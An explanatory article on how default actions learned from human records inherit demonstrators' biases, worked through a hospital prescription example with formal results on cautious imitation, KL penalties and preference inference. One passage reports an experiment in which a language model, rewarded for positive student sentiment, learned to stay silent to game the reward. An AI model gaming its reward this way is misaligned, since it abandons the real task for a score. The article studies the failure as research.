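# Biases that learned default actions inherit from human demonstrators

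## What a learned default action is and where it comes from

A default action is what an artificial agent does when it has no agreed reason to do something else. Cautious agents need one because they keep several plausible models of the world, and their predictions can differ about whether a step would help. The default may be to do nothing, ask a person, or copy what people usually do in the same situation. Designers estimate a learned default from records of human behaviour instead of writing it by hand. The people in those records are called demonstrators, and the default can inherit their bad habits along with their skill.

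An imaginary agent reviews prescriptions in a hospital. It can leave a prescription as the doctor wrote it or change it by lowering the dose, or by swapping or stopping the drug. The agent has three models of how the patient will respond, and leaves each prescription unchanged unless all three predict that a change would be better.

### The unanimity rule

The rule behind this agent comes from economics. Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, described a decision maker who cannot settle on one probability for an uncertain event and so works with a whole set of probability distributions. Write $P$ for that set, $d$ for the default, $a$ for an alternative and $u$ for utility, the value of an outcome. The decision maker leaves the default only under this condition:

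$$\text{choose } a \text{ over } d \iff \mathbb{E}_p[u(a)] > \mathbb{E}_p[u(d)] \text{ for every } p \in P.$$

*Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020), which covers the same family of preferences, explains the name "unanimity rule" by comparing each distribution to an expert. The rule requires all the experts to agree. Medicine is a natural setting for it. *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning* (2020) uses an established treatment as the default and a new treatment as the alternative.

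Suppose the hospital agent is considering a lower dose, and its three models give these expected values on some common scale of benefit to the patient:

| Model | Leave unchanged | Lower the dose | Gain from the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | +3 |
| B | 2 | 4 | +2 |
| C | 5 | 4 | −1 |

Model C blocks the change, so the prescription stays the same. An agent that averaged the models with equal weight would find a gain of about 1.3 and lower the dose. An agent that followed maximin, the rule of picking the option whose worst case is least bad, would also lower the dose, because the worst case is 4 with the lower dose and 1 without it. Guarding against the worst outcome and staying put are therefore different kinds of caution, and in this example they lead to opposite choices.

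Suppose instead that doctors in this hospital nearly always lower the dose for such patients, and the designer makes that the default. The agent would then leave the order alone only if all three models supported doing so. Only model C does, so the agent lowers the dose, even though the patient and the models are the same as before. Because the default determines the outcome whenever the models disagree, a bias in the default matters more than a bias in one model among several.

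The formula above combines a preference ordering with what Bewley called the inertia assumption: there is a status quo, and a person stays with it unless an alternative is preferable. When two options are incomparable, choosing either is equally rational, and he wrote that inertia "is not a consequence of rationality", only consistent with it. Inertia is still useful because it requires every move to be an improvement under every distribution. Without it, someone who chose haphazardly among incomparable options could go round in a circle, paying a little at each step. But the status quo in Bewley's main version is planned behaviour, which is whatever the decision maker intended to do before a new option appeared. A learned default replaces that plan with other people's past behaviour. Bewley's defence of inertia does not cover this substitution, so a designer who makes it needs a separate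 reason to trust those people.

### Four places to get a default

Doing nothing is not always a safe default action, although it looks like the obvious candidate and much of the technical work on side effects starts there. Researchers in that field penalise an agent for the changes it makes to its surroundings, often measured against what would have happened had it taken no action. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that this baseline is a reference point for measuring impact, so the agent does not have to carry it out. An actual fallback does have to be carried out, however. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that inaction would be safe for a cleaning robot in many cases, but an agent that does nothing while driving on a highway will probably crash. One variant of the baseline resets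 to the latest state at every step. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced a simulated environment for testing side effects, warns that this variant may favour inaction by agents "precisely when safety demands that they act".

An agent can harm a patient by leaving a prescription alone, because the order stays in effect. If the patient's kidneys begin to fail, a dose that was correct last week can become an overdose, and the patient will keep receiving it unless the order is changed. This danger is less obvious than the car's, since no one crashes if the agent stays idle for a minute, so a prescription can seem closer to the cleaning robot.

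The designer could instead write a safe action by hand, such as "hold the next dose of any drug on this list and page the pharmacist". Lindner and colleagues consider this approach for tasks that need continuous control. Experts can sometimes specify a policy (a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation) that they know to be safe, but the work is slow and not always feasible. Lindner and colleagues call the general problem open. A hospital has thousands of combinations of drug, patient and illness, so a hand-written list will have gaps.

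If an agent can ask a person live, its designers don't have to write down a default action. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that can hand a decision to a mentor, either a human or a policy that the designers already know to be safe. The imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) asks its demonstrator to act when its models of that demonstrator disagree. Both papers prove, under their assumptions, that requests for help become rare over time.

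Rare requests can still arrive all at once. On a Saturday in December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop by default, but a car may first ask for a confirmation check. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the burst of requests created a backlog. In some cases the delayed responses added to congestion on already jammed streets. The company had introduced the checks out of caution when its deployment was small, and it said afterwards that it was refining them to suit its present scale. This is the company's own account, and it gives no count of the delays. One unusual event can make many copies of an agent uncertain at the same time, so demand for human answers peaks when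 the people are busiest. An agent also needs a default for what to do while it waits for an answer.

Records are appealing because they are available at any hour, cover cases that nobody thought to write rules for, and show people acting where inaction would have been dangerous. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) gives a formal precedent for relying on them. Its algorithms learn from a fixed set of past decisions and cannot experiment. In the simplest version, if the data show an action fewer than a set number of times in a given state, the new policy must give that action the same probability as the old policy did. Elsewhere the algorithm may look for improvements, with the aim that the new policy performs no more than a small margin worse than the old one in every plausible model. This approach is closely related to the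 unanimity rule, with the demonstrators' behaviour as $d$.

The earlier algorithms in this line needed the old policy as an input. Simão and colleagues noticed that in dialogue systems and in medicine there is often no such thing to hand over: one has the observations and the actions people took, but not the rule they followed. So they estimated it by counting:

$$\hat{\pi}(a \mid s) = \frac{N(s,a)}{N(s)},$$

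where $N(s)$ is the number of recorded decisions in situation $s$ and $N(s,a)$ is the number in which the person chose $a$. Suppose that doctors met one kind of order 100 times, left it unchanged 90 times, lowered the dose 8 times and stopped the drug twice. The learned default then leaves such an order unchanged with probability 0.9. For a situation with no records at all, the same estimator gives every action equal probability. That is a harmless convention in a proof and an alarming one on a ward, where it would mean picking a treatment at random.

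In *On Deciding When to Decide*, Gilboa and Wang (2017) suggest that an employee who does not know how much to pay into a pension might do well to imitate the most common choice, since other people's choices can carry information she lacks. They add that this habit can also produce herds, in which everyone copies everyone else and the result is a poor decision. An automated default raises that risk if its decisions enter the hospital's records and the next version learns from them. Cohen and Hutter also observe that in a changing environment, an action may no longer be safe even if a mentor was seen taking it in the same state before.

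### Behavioural cloning

Counting works only when the same situation recurs often. Two patients are never quite alike, so designers fit a model that generalises from similar cases. The standard method is behavioural cloning, in which a model is trained to predict the demonstrator's action from what was observed, and the system then acts on the prediction. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, divides the method into collecting demonstrations (from a human operator's logs, for example), choosing a loss function that measures the gap between predicted and demonstrated actions, and adjusting the model's parameters to minimise the loss.

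For a choice among separate actions, the usual loss is the one that Han, Vanniasinghe and colleagues (2025) write out in *Ratatouille*, a paper on robots that move among pedestrians:

$$L(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[-\log \pi(a \mid s)\right].$$

$D$ is the set of recorded pairs of situation and action. The loss is small when the policy gives high probability to what the person did, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Minimising it is maximum likelihood estimation, as *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) explains, which chooses the policy that makes the recorded behaviour most probable. For the 100 orders above, with no other information, this gives the same probabilities as counting, 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. For a continuous quantity such as a dose, Han and colleagues give the loss as the squared difference between the predicted and the recorded action.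 A model that outputs a single number under that loss learns the average. If half the doctors order 10 mg and half order 20 mg for sound reasons that the records omit, the model outputs 15 mg, a dose none of them ordered.

Neither formula contains a term for whether the patient recovered. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) states that behavioural cloning instead assumes the expert acts optimally. If the expert makes mistakes, a model with a perfect score reproduces them.

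*Principles of Robot Autonomy* names covariate shift as one of the main obstacles to trusting cloned policies. Covariate shift is a mismatch between the situations in the training records and those the policy encounters in use. The policy can cause some of this mismatch itself, because its small errors lead to situations the demonstrators never got into. A default is especially exposed to covariate shift because the agent falls back on it when its models disagree, which tends to happen in unusual cases, where there are the fewest records.

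### Noise and shared bias

Demonstrators' errors come in two sorts, and more data cures only one of them. Noise is error that varies from one decision or one person to the next and tends to cancel in an average. Shared bias is error that most demonstrators make in the same direction, so that averaging keeps it. For a dose, one can write doctor $i$'s order as

$$y_i = y^* + b + \varepsilon_i,$$

with $y^*$ the right dose, $b$ the shared bias and $\varepsilon_i$ the noise, which averages zero. Say the right dose is 10 mg, doctors order 12 mg on average, and individual orders scatter around that with a standard deviation of 4 mg. If the errors are independent, the average of 16 orders has a standard error of 1 mg. With 10,000 orders the standard error falls to 0.04 mg, and the average settles ever more exactly on 12. A bigger archive makes the default look more reliable while leaving the whole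 2 mg in place.

When an agent chooses among separate actions, the result also depends on how it uses the probabilities it has learned. If doctors should always leave a certain class of orders alone but accidentally alter one in ten, an agent that samples from the learned probabilities repeats those errors at the same rate, while an agent that always takes the most likely action eliminates them. But if doctors should change another class of orders and, out of shared habit, leave nine in ten alone, always taking the most likely action also raises the error rate from 90% to 100%. This is bias amplification, in which a model shows a bias more strongly than the human data it learned from.

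Whether an error counts as noise or as shared bias also depends on whose decisions went into the records. A default trained only on one ward's records will learn that ward's odd custom as the rule, while the same custom would have little effect on a default trained on a national database.

### What a copy can carry over or add

Most obviously, a learned default inherits its demonstrators' poor choices. If most doctors in the records misjudge how a drug behaves in older patients, the default will reflect the same mistake. One doctor's error affects only that doctor's patients, but the default applies the common error to every order on which the models disagree.

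Demonstrators may also lean towards inaction. Psychologists have studied two such biases in experiments. Omission bias is judging harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm caused by not acting, and status-quo bias is preferring an option because it is the current or preset one. In the hospital, both favour leaving an order unchanged, since that is both an omission and the status quo. The records add to the problem because an order that a doctor weighed and approved can look identical to one that nobody reviewed. The designer's unanimity rule already makes change difficult, and a default learned from reluctant demonstrators makes it more difficult.

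Skew depends on who the demonstrators are and whom they serve. Records from a large teaching hospital reflect the customs of its staff and the needs of its usual patients. If those doctors responded less readily to complaints of pain from one group of patients than from another, the usual action differs between the groups, and the learned default repeats that difference. An average over all patients can hide it completely.

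Causal confusion is an error that a model trained to copy people adds by itself, when it relies on a cue that accompanied their actions but did not cause them. Suppose that whenever doctors decide to change an order, they first type a note explaining why, and the model observes the note. The model can predict the records almost perfectly from the note alone, by changing the order when there is a note and leaving it when there is none. When the model is used on new orders, before anyone has typed anything, it finds no notes and leaves every prescription as it is, which an observer would find hard to distinguish from caution.

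## Formal results on cautious imitation

Both idealised agents that ask people for help have a mathematical guarantee that limits harm those people would rarely or never have caused. The guarantee does much less to limit harm that they cause regularly, which is the kind a learned default is most likely to inherit.

### The pessimistic agent

The agent that Cohen and Hutter describe receives a reward between 0 and 1 at every step. It has a set of world-models, each of which predicts the next observation and reward from the whole history and the next action. It starts with a degree of belief in each model, called the model's weight, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule as observations arrive.

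To choose an action, the agent ranks the models by weight and takes them from the top until together they cover more than a fixed share $\beta$ of its belief. Suppose the hospital agent has four models with weights of 0.60, 0.25, 0.12 and 0.03. It keeps two of them if $\beta$ is 0.80 and three if $\beta$ is 0.95. Write $\mathcal{M}^\beta$ for the models it keeps, and $V_\nu^\pi$ for the value of policy $\pi$ in model $\nu$, which is the expected sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less. The agent follows the policy

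$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^\beta} V_\nu^\pi.$$

This is maximin applied to whole policies, and it differs from Bewley's unanimity rule, as the earlier prescription example showed. The formula contains no default because it does not privilege any action.

A pessimistic agent has little reason to try anything new and could settle for a poor policy forever. Its default action is therefore to ask a human mentor, which it does when there is a chance that the mentor would do much better. At each step, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, in proportion to its beliefs, and calculates the value $X$ that this mentor would achieve in this world. It then adds a positive random number $Z$ to $Y$, the worst-case value of its own best policy, and defers to the mentor if $X > Y + Z$. It also defers whenever $Y$ is zero. If $X$ is 0.7, $Y$ is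 0.5 and $Z$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2, the agent defers one time in ten.

Cohen and Hutter assume that the true world and the true mentor are both among the agent's models. They prove that, with probability 1, the value of the agent's policy eventually approaches or exceeds the mentor's, and the probability of deferring falls to zero. The result doesn't bound how long this takes. Nobody can bound the agent's losses in a fully general environment, because it may contain traps the agent can't recover from.

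Their safety theorem concerns events without precedent. Let $E$ be any event simple enough for the world-models to detect, such as the agent stopping a transplant patient's anti-rejection drug. Then

$$\Pr[\text{the agent never causes } E \text{ for the first time}] \ \ge\ 1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)},$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the initial weight of the true world-model $\mu$. The proof uses an imaginary twin of that model. The twin makes the same predictions until $E$ happens and then pays zero reward forever. Since the two have agreed about everything so far, no observation can lower the twin's weight relative to the true model's, and $c_E$ is the fixed ratio between them. If $\beta$ is high enough for the twin to be among the models the agent keeps, the worst case for causing $E$ is zero, and the agent does something else or defers.

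The required pessimism can be extreme. If the true model starts with a weight of 0.01 and the twin with a thousandth of that, $\beta$ must be 0.9999999 to hold the chance of failure to 1%. Cohen and Hutter suggest having the mentor make many decisions at the start, which would raise the weight of the true model. They also say that their agent is computable in practice only with very simple sets of models.

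The guarantee no longer covers an event once it has happened. If the mentor has already left one patient on an overdose, the theorem no longer rules out the agent doing the same. The reward can still correct the agent. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads gives a reward of 1 while tails gives a half. Whatever the value of $\beta$, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, so it can move away from a mentor's habit if the reward reflects the harm that habit does.

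A bias against an action is harder for the agent to overcome if the mentor never takes that action. As $\beta$ approaches 1, the probability that the agent never takes an action the mentor would never take also approaches 1 (again provided that the models can identify those actions). For example, if doctors stop a useless drug for one patient in fifty, a pessimistic agent could learn to stop it more often. But if no doctor ever stops it, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably keep every patient on it.

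### Imitation by minimum probability

In 2022, Cohen and colleagues dropped the reward and kept the pessimism. Their imitator has no models of the world, only models of the demonstrator, and again it weighs them by Bayes' rule. A model enters the top set if its weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it. A smaller $\alpha$ admits more models. The imitator then gives each action $a$, after history $h$, the lowest probability that any top model gives it:

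$$\pi^{i}(a \mid h) = \min_{\pi' \in \text{top set}} \pi'(a \mid h), \qquad \theta(h) = 1 - \sum_a \pi^{i}(a \mid h).$$

When the models disagree, these minimums add up to less than 1. The remainder, $\theta$, is the probability that the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

Suppose the hospital agent has three equally weighted models of its doctors, which give "leave unchanged" probabilities of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80 for an order, and "change" probabilities of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20. The minimum for leaving is 0.80 and the minimum for changing is 0.10, so the agent asks a doctor with the remaining probability of 0.10. If the doctors truly leave the order unchanged 85% of the time, the total rate of leaving it is $0.80 + 0.10 \times 0.85 = 0.885$. This is 3.5 percentage points higher than the doctors' own rate. The order is changed 11.5% of the time instead of 15%, a drop of almost a quarter.

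Taking the minimum removed 0.05 of probability from each action, and the doctors' answers returned most of what was removed to the action they already preferred. The shift does not always favour inaction. If the doctors' true rate of inaction were 0.90, the total would be 0.89, slightly below their own rate. The total exceeds the true rate whenever the true rate is below about 0.889, and the effect disappears as the models come to agree.

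The shift also depends on someone being there to answer. A designer has to decide what happens to the 10% of orders that prompt a question when no doctor responds, and the obvious choices push further towards inaction:

| What happens to the questions | Leave unchanged | Change |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor answers, at the true rate of 0.85 | 0.885 | 0.115 |
| The agent draws again between its own two options | 0.889 | 0.111 |
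| The order stands until someone answers | 0.900 | 0.100 |

Cohen and colleagues' guarantees require realizability, their term for the assumption that the true demonstrator is one of the models in the imitator's set. If that model has initial weight $w$, it stays in the top set forever with probability at least $1 - \alpha/w$. As long as it does, the imitator's choices converge to the demonstrator's, and its questions become rare enough that the cubes of the asking probabilities have a finite expected sum.

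That sum can be very large. With two actions, three equally weighted models and $\alpha$ at one thirtieth, there is up to a 10% chance that the true model drops out at some point, and the upper limit on the sum is about 4.5 million. An agent that asked the demonstrator one time in ten could make 4.5 billion decisions before reaching that limit. The results were much better in a toy simulation of a travel agent choosing restaurants for three fussy clients, with about half a million candidate models of her behaviour that included the true one by construction. Over 32,768 steps, of which about 12,000 involved a client, the imitator asked her roughly 487 times on average, and no client quit in any of 20 runs.

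The main safety result is that events unlikely under the demonstrator stay unlikely under the imitator. For a single decision, suppose the true demonstrator is in the top set and takes an action with probability $p$. The minimum for that action is then at most $p$, and asking adds $\theta p$, so the total is at most $(1+\theta)p$. With $\theta$ at 0.10, a mistake that doctors make once in 1,000 orders happens at most 1.1 times in 1,000 under the imitator.

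Small increases can multiply over a long run, however, and the theorem for whole histories is much weaker. Its upper bound on the probability of a bad event falls only with a power of the logarithm as the event becomes rarer under the demonstrator. For the same three models over 1,000 decisions, if an event's probability under the doctors drops from one in a million to one in a trillion, the bound falls by a factor of less than three. Both bounds are far above 1, so they rule nothing out. The theorem is reassuring about the direction of the effect for extremely unlikely events, but it offers little to a hospital that needs a numerical estimate of the risk.

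Realizability is also a strong assumption. Cohen and colleagues concede that it is infeasible in many settings, since any computational model of a person will differ somewhat from the person. They offer no general way to set $\alpha$, because a good value depends on the unknown $w$.

Even if every assumption holds, the guarantee does not filter out harms that demonstrators cause often. Suppose doctors overlook failing kidneys in 40% of the cases where they should lower a dose. That harm is likely under the demonstrator, so the theorem does not rule it out, and an imitator that converges to the doctors will also overlook failing kidneys in 40% of those cases. Asking does not help much, because the imitator asks when it is unsure what a doctor would do, not what a doctor should do. A widely shared bias is easy to predict, so the imitator's models soon agree about it and the imitator stops asking.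 The result is better suited to disasters that no competent doctor would cause, which are the kind at issue in the claim that imitation is existentially safe.

### What unanimity corrects and what it misses

Unlike a pure imitator, an agent that follows the unanimity rule with a learned default has models of what happens to the patient, so it can depart from what the demonstrators would do. Suppose the default, copied from doctors, is to leave a certain dose unchanged, and three models predict gains of +3, +2 and +1 from lowering it. Because all three gains are positive, the agent lowers the dose, even if 90% of the doctors would have left it alone. The rule corrects any habit that is worse than an alternative on every model, however common the habit is.

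Contested cases get no such correction. If one model puts the gain at −1, the default applies, along with whatever bias produced it. More caution makes contested cases more common, because adding a model can block a change but can never unblock one. If a change would help, and each model independently has a 0.9 probability of rating it as beneficial, three models will all do so 73% of the time and ten models only 35% of the time. Real models would be less independent, which weakens the effect, but adding models for safety still leaves more decisions to the default.

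The models can also share the demonstrators' bias. Requiring unanimity protects against errors that differ between models, but not against errors they share. If doctors seldom lower a dose, the records contain little evidence of what lowering it does. If they lower it mainly for the sickest patients, the outcomes will look poor because those patients were sicker. Suppose these problems make every model underestimate the gain by 1.5. The three estimates become +1.5, +0.5 and −0.5, so the models no longer agree. If they underestimate it by 4, all three estimates are negative. The agent would then abandon even a good hand-written default of lowering the dose, because every model wrongly rates leaving the order alone as better.

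A learned default can therefore benefit from the rule only if the models have some outcome evidence that did not come from the same habits. A trial that assigned doses at random would provide such evidence. More records of ordinary practice would mostly repeat what the models already contain.

### Staying close to a learned imitator

Designers can use a copy of human behaviour in another way, by letting an agent pursue rewards while penalising it for straying from the copy. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

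$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \rho) = \sum_a \pi(a) \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\rho(a)},$$

where $\pi$ is the agent's policy and $\rho$ the copy's. It grows large when the agent often does something that the copy would almost never do. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that this limit is weak when $\rho$ is a learned imitator instead of the trusted people themselves.

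A good imitator has to be humble in unfamiliar situations. It has not seen enough to rule out every action that the demonstrators would in fact never take, so it gives some of them a small probability. Sampled directly, these actions would rarely appear. An optimiser can seek them out. The appendix to *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the policy that best trades reward $R$ against the penalty:

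$$\pi^*(a) \propto \rho(a)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{R(a)}{\lambda}\right),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the imitator gives some harmful action a probability of 0.001, and a faulty reward scores that action 1 and everything else 0. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the formula multiplies the action's odds by about 22,000 and its probability rises to 96%. If $\rho$ were the real doctors, who never do this, the starting probability would be zero and would remain zero.

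KL divergence therefore does not behave like ordinary distance. The agent and the demonstrators can each be close to the imitator while the agent is infinitely far from the demonstrators. Cohen and colleagues also show that, for an ideal Bayesian imitator, some nearly reward-maximising policy always lies within a modest KL limit once an unprecedented event has occurred, provided the event and the reward are simple to describe. In the proof, every model of the demonstrator has a twin that behaves identically until the new event and then pursues reward. Describing the twin takes only a slightly longer program, so the ideal imitator gives it some weight, and past data cannot rule it out because the event had never happened before. A twin of this kind made the agent hold back in the 2020 theorem, but here it allows the agent to misbehave within the KL limit. More training data helps only by making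 the simplest event that has not yet occurred more complex, and that happens extremely slowly.

The authors also tried a version of this on a real language model, Mixtral-8x7B. It played a teacher in a written conversation and was rewarded for positive sentiment in the student's replies. The agent could depart from the original model by a total of 10 or 20 nats per conversation. With 20 nats it learned to say nothing at all. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5, and although falling silent used up some of the nats, staying silent used almost none. With 10 nats the agent did this less reliably. A 10-nat limit roughly allows behaviour that the original model would produce once in 22,000 conversations, and the authors doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering students with silence. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts, it rated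 the original model's teaching above the 20-nat agent's about 89% of the time.

The experiment was small, with three runs at the higher limit and four at the lower, one of which the authors discarded. They say that their model was too weak to exhibit the full theorem, and that silence was not simple for the reason the theory gives, which is that it maximised reward. Still, the result shows that a moderate limit can fail in practice. It may also bear on default actions, because the odd behaviour the optimiser found was a form of doing nothing.

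The minimum-probability imitator would fix this limit in theory. When the true demonstrator is in its top set, it never overestimates the probability of what the demonstrator would do, so an agent within a given distance of it is at least that close to the real demonstrator. Cohen and colleagues describe the change as one from "don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "don't do anything I mightn't do". Nobody knows how to compute such an imitator at scale. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might approximate it, but they hesitate to recommend this where catastrophes are possible. There may also be no acceptable policy near the imitator, in which case the agent must ask for help or decline to act.

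This repair does not remove shared bias, which is a separate problem. Cohen and colleagues trust the demonstrator only to avoid particular bad outcomes, so an agent that stays close to the demonstrator also stays close to ordinary bad habits. The penalty even works against correcting them. If doctors wrongly leave 90% of some class of orders unchanged, an agent that always changes such orders incurs a penalty of $\log 10$, or about 2.3 nats, each time, which adds up to 230 nats over 100 orders. A single disastrous action to which the imitator assigns probability 0.001 adds only about 6.9 nats. A total limit of 20 nats would therefore rule out correcting all 100 orders but allow the disastrous action.

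Errors in a learned default matter more when an agent optimises against it. An agent that only samples from the default when its models disagree will take a stray action with about the probability the default assigns to it, which is 0.001 in the example. A default used to restrain a reward-seeking agent must be far more accurate, because its smallest probabilities matter most and are the least reliable.

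### Preferences and biases in the same records

If imitation keeps the demonstrators' biases, a designer might instead try to infer what the demonstrators wanted and pursue that. The usual technique is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone is not enough to identify the reward function.

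We can model a person as a reward function $R$, which describes what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all of the person's skill, errors and biases. The observed policy is $\pi = p(R)$. For any policy $\pi$ and any reward function $R$, some planner satisfies this equation, because we can choose the planner that produces $\pi$ whatever the reward is.

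Suppose doctors leave 90% of a class of orders unchanged. Leaving them may usually be best, and the doctors may be competent. Lowering the dose may usually be best, and the doctors may have an omission bias. Or the doctors may want to harm their patients but be so bad at it that they mostly help them. All three explanations predict the same records. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the policy perfectly, so more records would not help to distinguish them. An agent that picks the wrong explanation can do great damage. Whatever the agent does, its loss is at least half of the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits the behaviour.

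Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, does not resolve this kind of ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program, so the theory that people are malicious and incompetent is about as simple as the theory that they are well-meaning and competent. Some useless explanations are among the simplest, for example that people want nothing and just happen to behave as they do. The explanation most people would find reasonable is probably longer, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it appears. Armstrong and Mindermann support this last claim with qualitative arguments and state it as a conjecture.

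They conclude that an observer needs beliefs about what people are likely to want, or about what counts as reasonable behaviour, that observation cannot supply. They call these beliefs normative assumptions. People make such assumptions about each other all the time. In the hospital, a natural assumption is that doctors want patients to recover, so reluctance to act is a bias whenever recovery rates do not justify it. Someone who thinks that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one would call part of the same reluctance a preference. That disagreement affects what the default should be, and prescription records cannot resolve it.

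One reply is to learn the bias from data plus a few assumptions. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019). They assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way across similar tasks, and either that the demonstrator is close to optimal or that the observer already knows what the demonstrator wants in some of the tasks. They tested their method on simulated demonstrators moving around small grids, some of them short-sighted, overconfident or overcautious. Given 7,000 demonstrations with known goals and 1,000 with unknown goals, planning for the goals the method inferred earned 89.5% of the maximum reward on average. The figure was 67% when they wrongly assumed that demonstrators were perfect, and about 80% when they assumed that demonstrators err only at random.

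When Shah and colleagues neither started from the assumption that demonstrators are nearly optimal nor provided known goals, the average fell to 2.6% or lower. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem gives reason to expect such a collapse. With optimal demonstrators, the two learning methods earned about 87% and 86% of the maximum, compared with 98% for an exact model of the demonstrators' planning. Shah and colleagues call their findings mixed and note that they used simple simulated problems and no real people.

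A hospital could copy the more successful setup. A panel of specialists would determine the right decision for a sample of past orders, and the designer would measure how far, and in which direction, ordinary doctors departed from it. Using that measurement to correct the default elsewhere would require assuming that doctors show the same bias there. Shah and colleagues consider that assumption strong, since people may use different rules of thumb for different tasks.

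Another reply accepts that any model of human bias will be somewhat wrong and asks how much the error matters. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, begin with bad news. When actions are continuous, as doses are, an arbitrarily small error in the model of the human can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. Their construction is contrived, though, because it distorts the demonstrator's behaviour at exactly the actions that appear in the data. Under a smoothness condition they obtain a much friendlier bound:

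$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \ \le\ \frac{2}{c}\ \mathbb{E}_s\!\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big)\right].$$

Here $\theta^*$ and $\tilde\theta$ are the parameters of the true and the inferred reward, $\pi^*$ is how the person actually behaves, $\tilde\pi$ is how the observer assumes the person behaves, and $c$ measures how strongly the smoothness condition (strong log-concavity) holds. Halving the error in the model of the human halves the upper bound on the error in the inferred reward. The smoothness condition roughly requires that making an option more rewarding never causes a person who already prefers it to switch away. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which it fails.

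They also collected data from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers used a behavioural clone of the ten players to represent their real behaviour. As they moved the assumed model from near-perfect play towards this clone, the error in the inferred position of the pad shrank steadily. Because the clone stood in for the players themselves, the experiment provides little evidence about errors that cloning introduces.

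Hong and colleagues assume that the data identify a single true reward, so their bound does not refute the impossibility result. The bound is useful once someone has made the normative assumption, because it suggests that a more accurate model of people's biases will usually give a better estimate of what they want. For a default action, that means measuring how strongly people prefer inaction when acting would lead to a comparable outcome. Ordinary records rarely contain such cases, so somebody has to construct them.

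## Experiments on people's preference for inaction and the status quo

Economists and psychologists have studied people's preference for inaction and the status quo since the 1980s. Most of their experiments use questionnaires that keep the options the same and vary only which one is already in place or which one requires someone to act.

### The pull of the current option

In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) gave hypothetical decisions to 486 students, mostly first-year business students. In one, the student inherits a large sum from a great-uncle and chooses among four investments. In other versions, the great-uncle has already put much of the money into one of the four, and the student can leave it there or move it at almost no cost. Each student saw only one version. Other questions were about a road-safety budget, a job offer and the colour of a new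 car.

The questions produced 66 comparisons. In 46 of them, students chose an option most often when it was already in place, less often when no option was, and least often when a rival was. If $n$ is the share who choose an option when nothing is in place, the results roughly fit two lines:

$$\text{option in place: } 0.17 + 0.83\,n \qquad\quad \text{rival in place: } 0.83\,n.$$

Being the status quo therefore raises the share of people choosing an option by about 15 percentage points if a tenth would otherwise choose it, and by less than 2 points if nine tenths would. Samuelson and Zeckhauser calculate that, among four options, the status quo can rank first with about 25% of choices even if only 9% of people would have picked it when no option was the status quo.

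If doctors behaved like these students, keeping a patient on their current treatment could be the most common choice in the records, even if only 9% of doctors would choose that treatment from the same four options for a new patient. An agent that always takes the most likely action would then choose it every time. The students were answering unpaid questions in class, so their answers are poor evidence of how large the effect is among doctors. But the arithmetic shows that a moderate bias in individuals can reverse the ranking of options that determines a learned default.

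People also favor the status quo when they choose quantities. Students playing a water commissioner during a drought gave a town an average of 153,000 acre-feet if the previous commissioner had given it 100,000, and 200,000 if the previous figure was 300,000. The gap between the new allocations was about a quarter of the gap between the old ones. A default dose learned from people with this bias could differ between two otherwise identical patients because their earlier doses differed.

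Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the questions with two groups of just over 300 Americans recruited online. They estimate that the original study had, on average, only a 57% chance of detecting effects of the size it reported. The evidence for the bias was strongest in the budget question, where the odds of choosing an option were at least 2.4 times as high when it was the current budget as when another option was. The bias also appeared in the questions about jobs and investments, although several of the differences were not statistically significant. Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents*, used a chatbot to ask 1,100 people these three questions. They found the bias again, both in the participants and in language models that simulated them.

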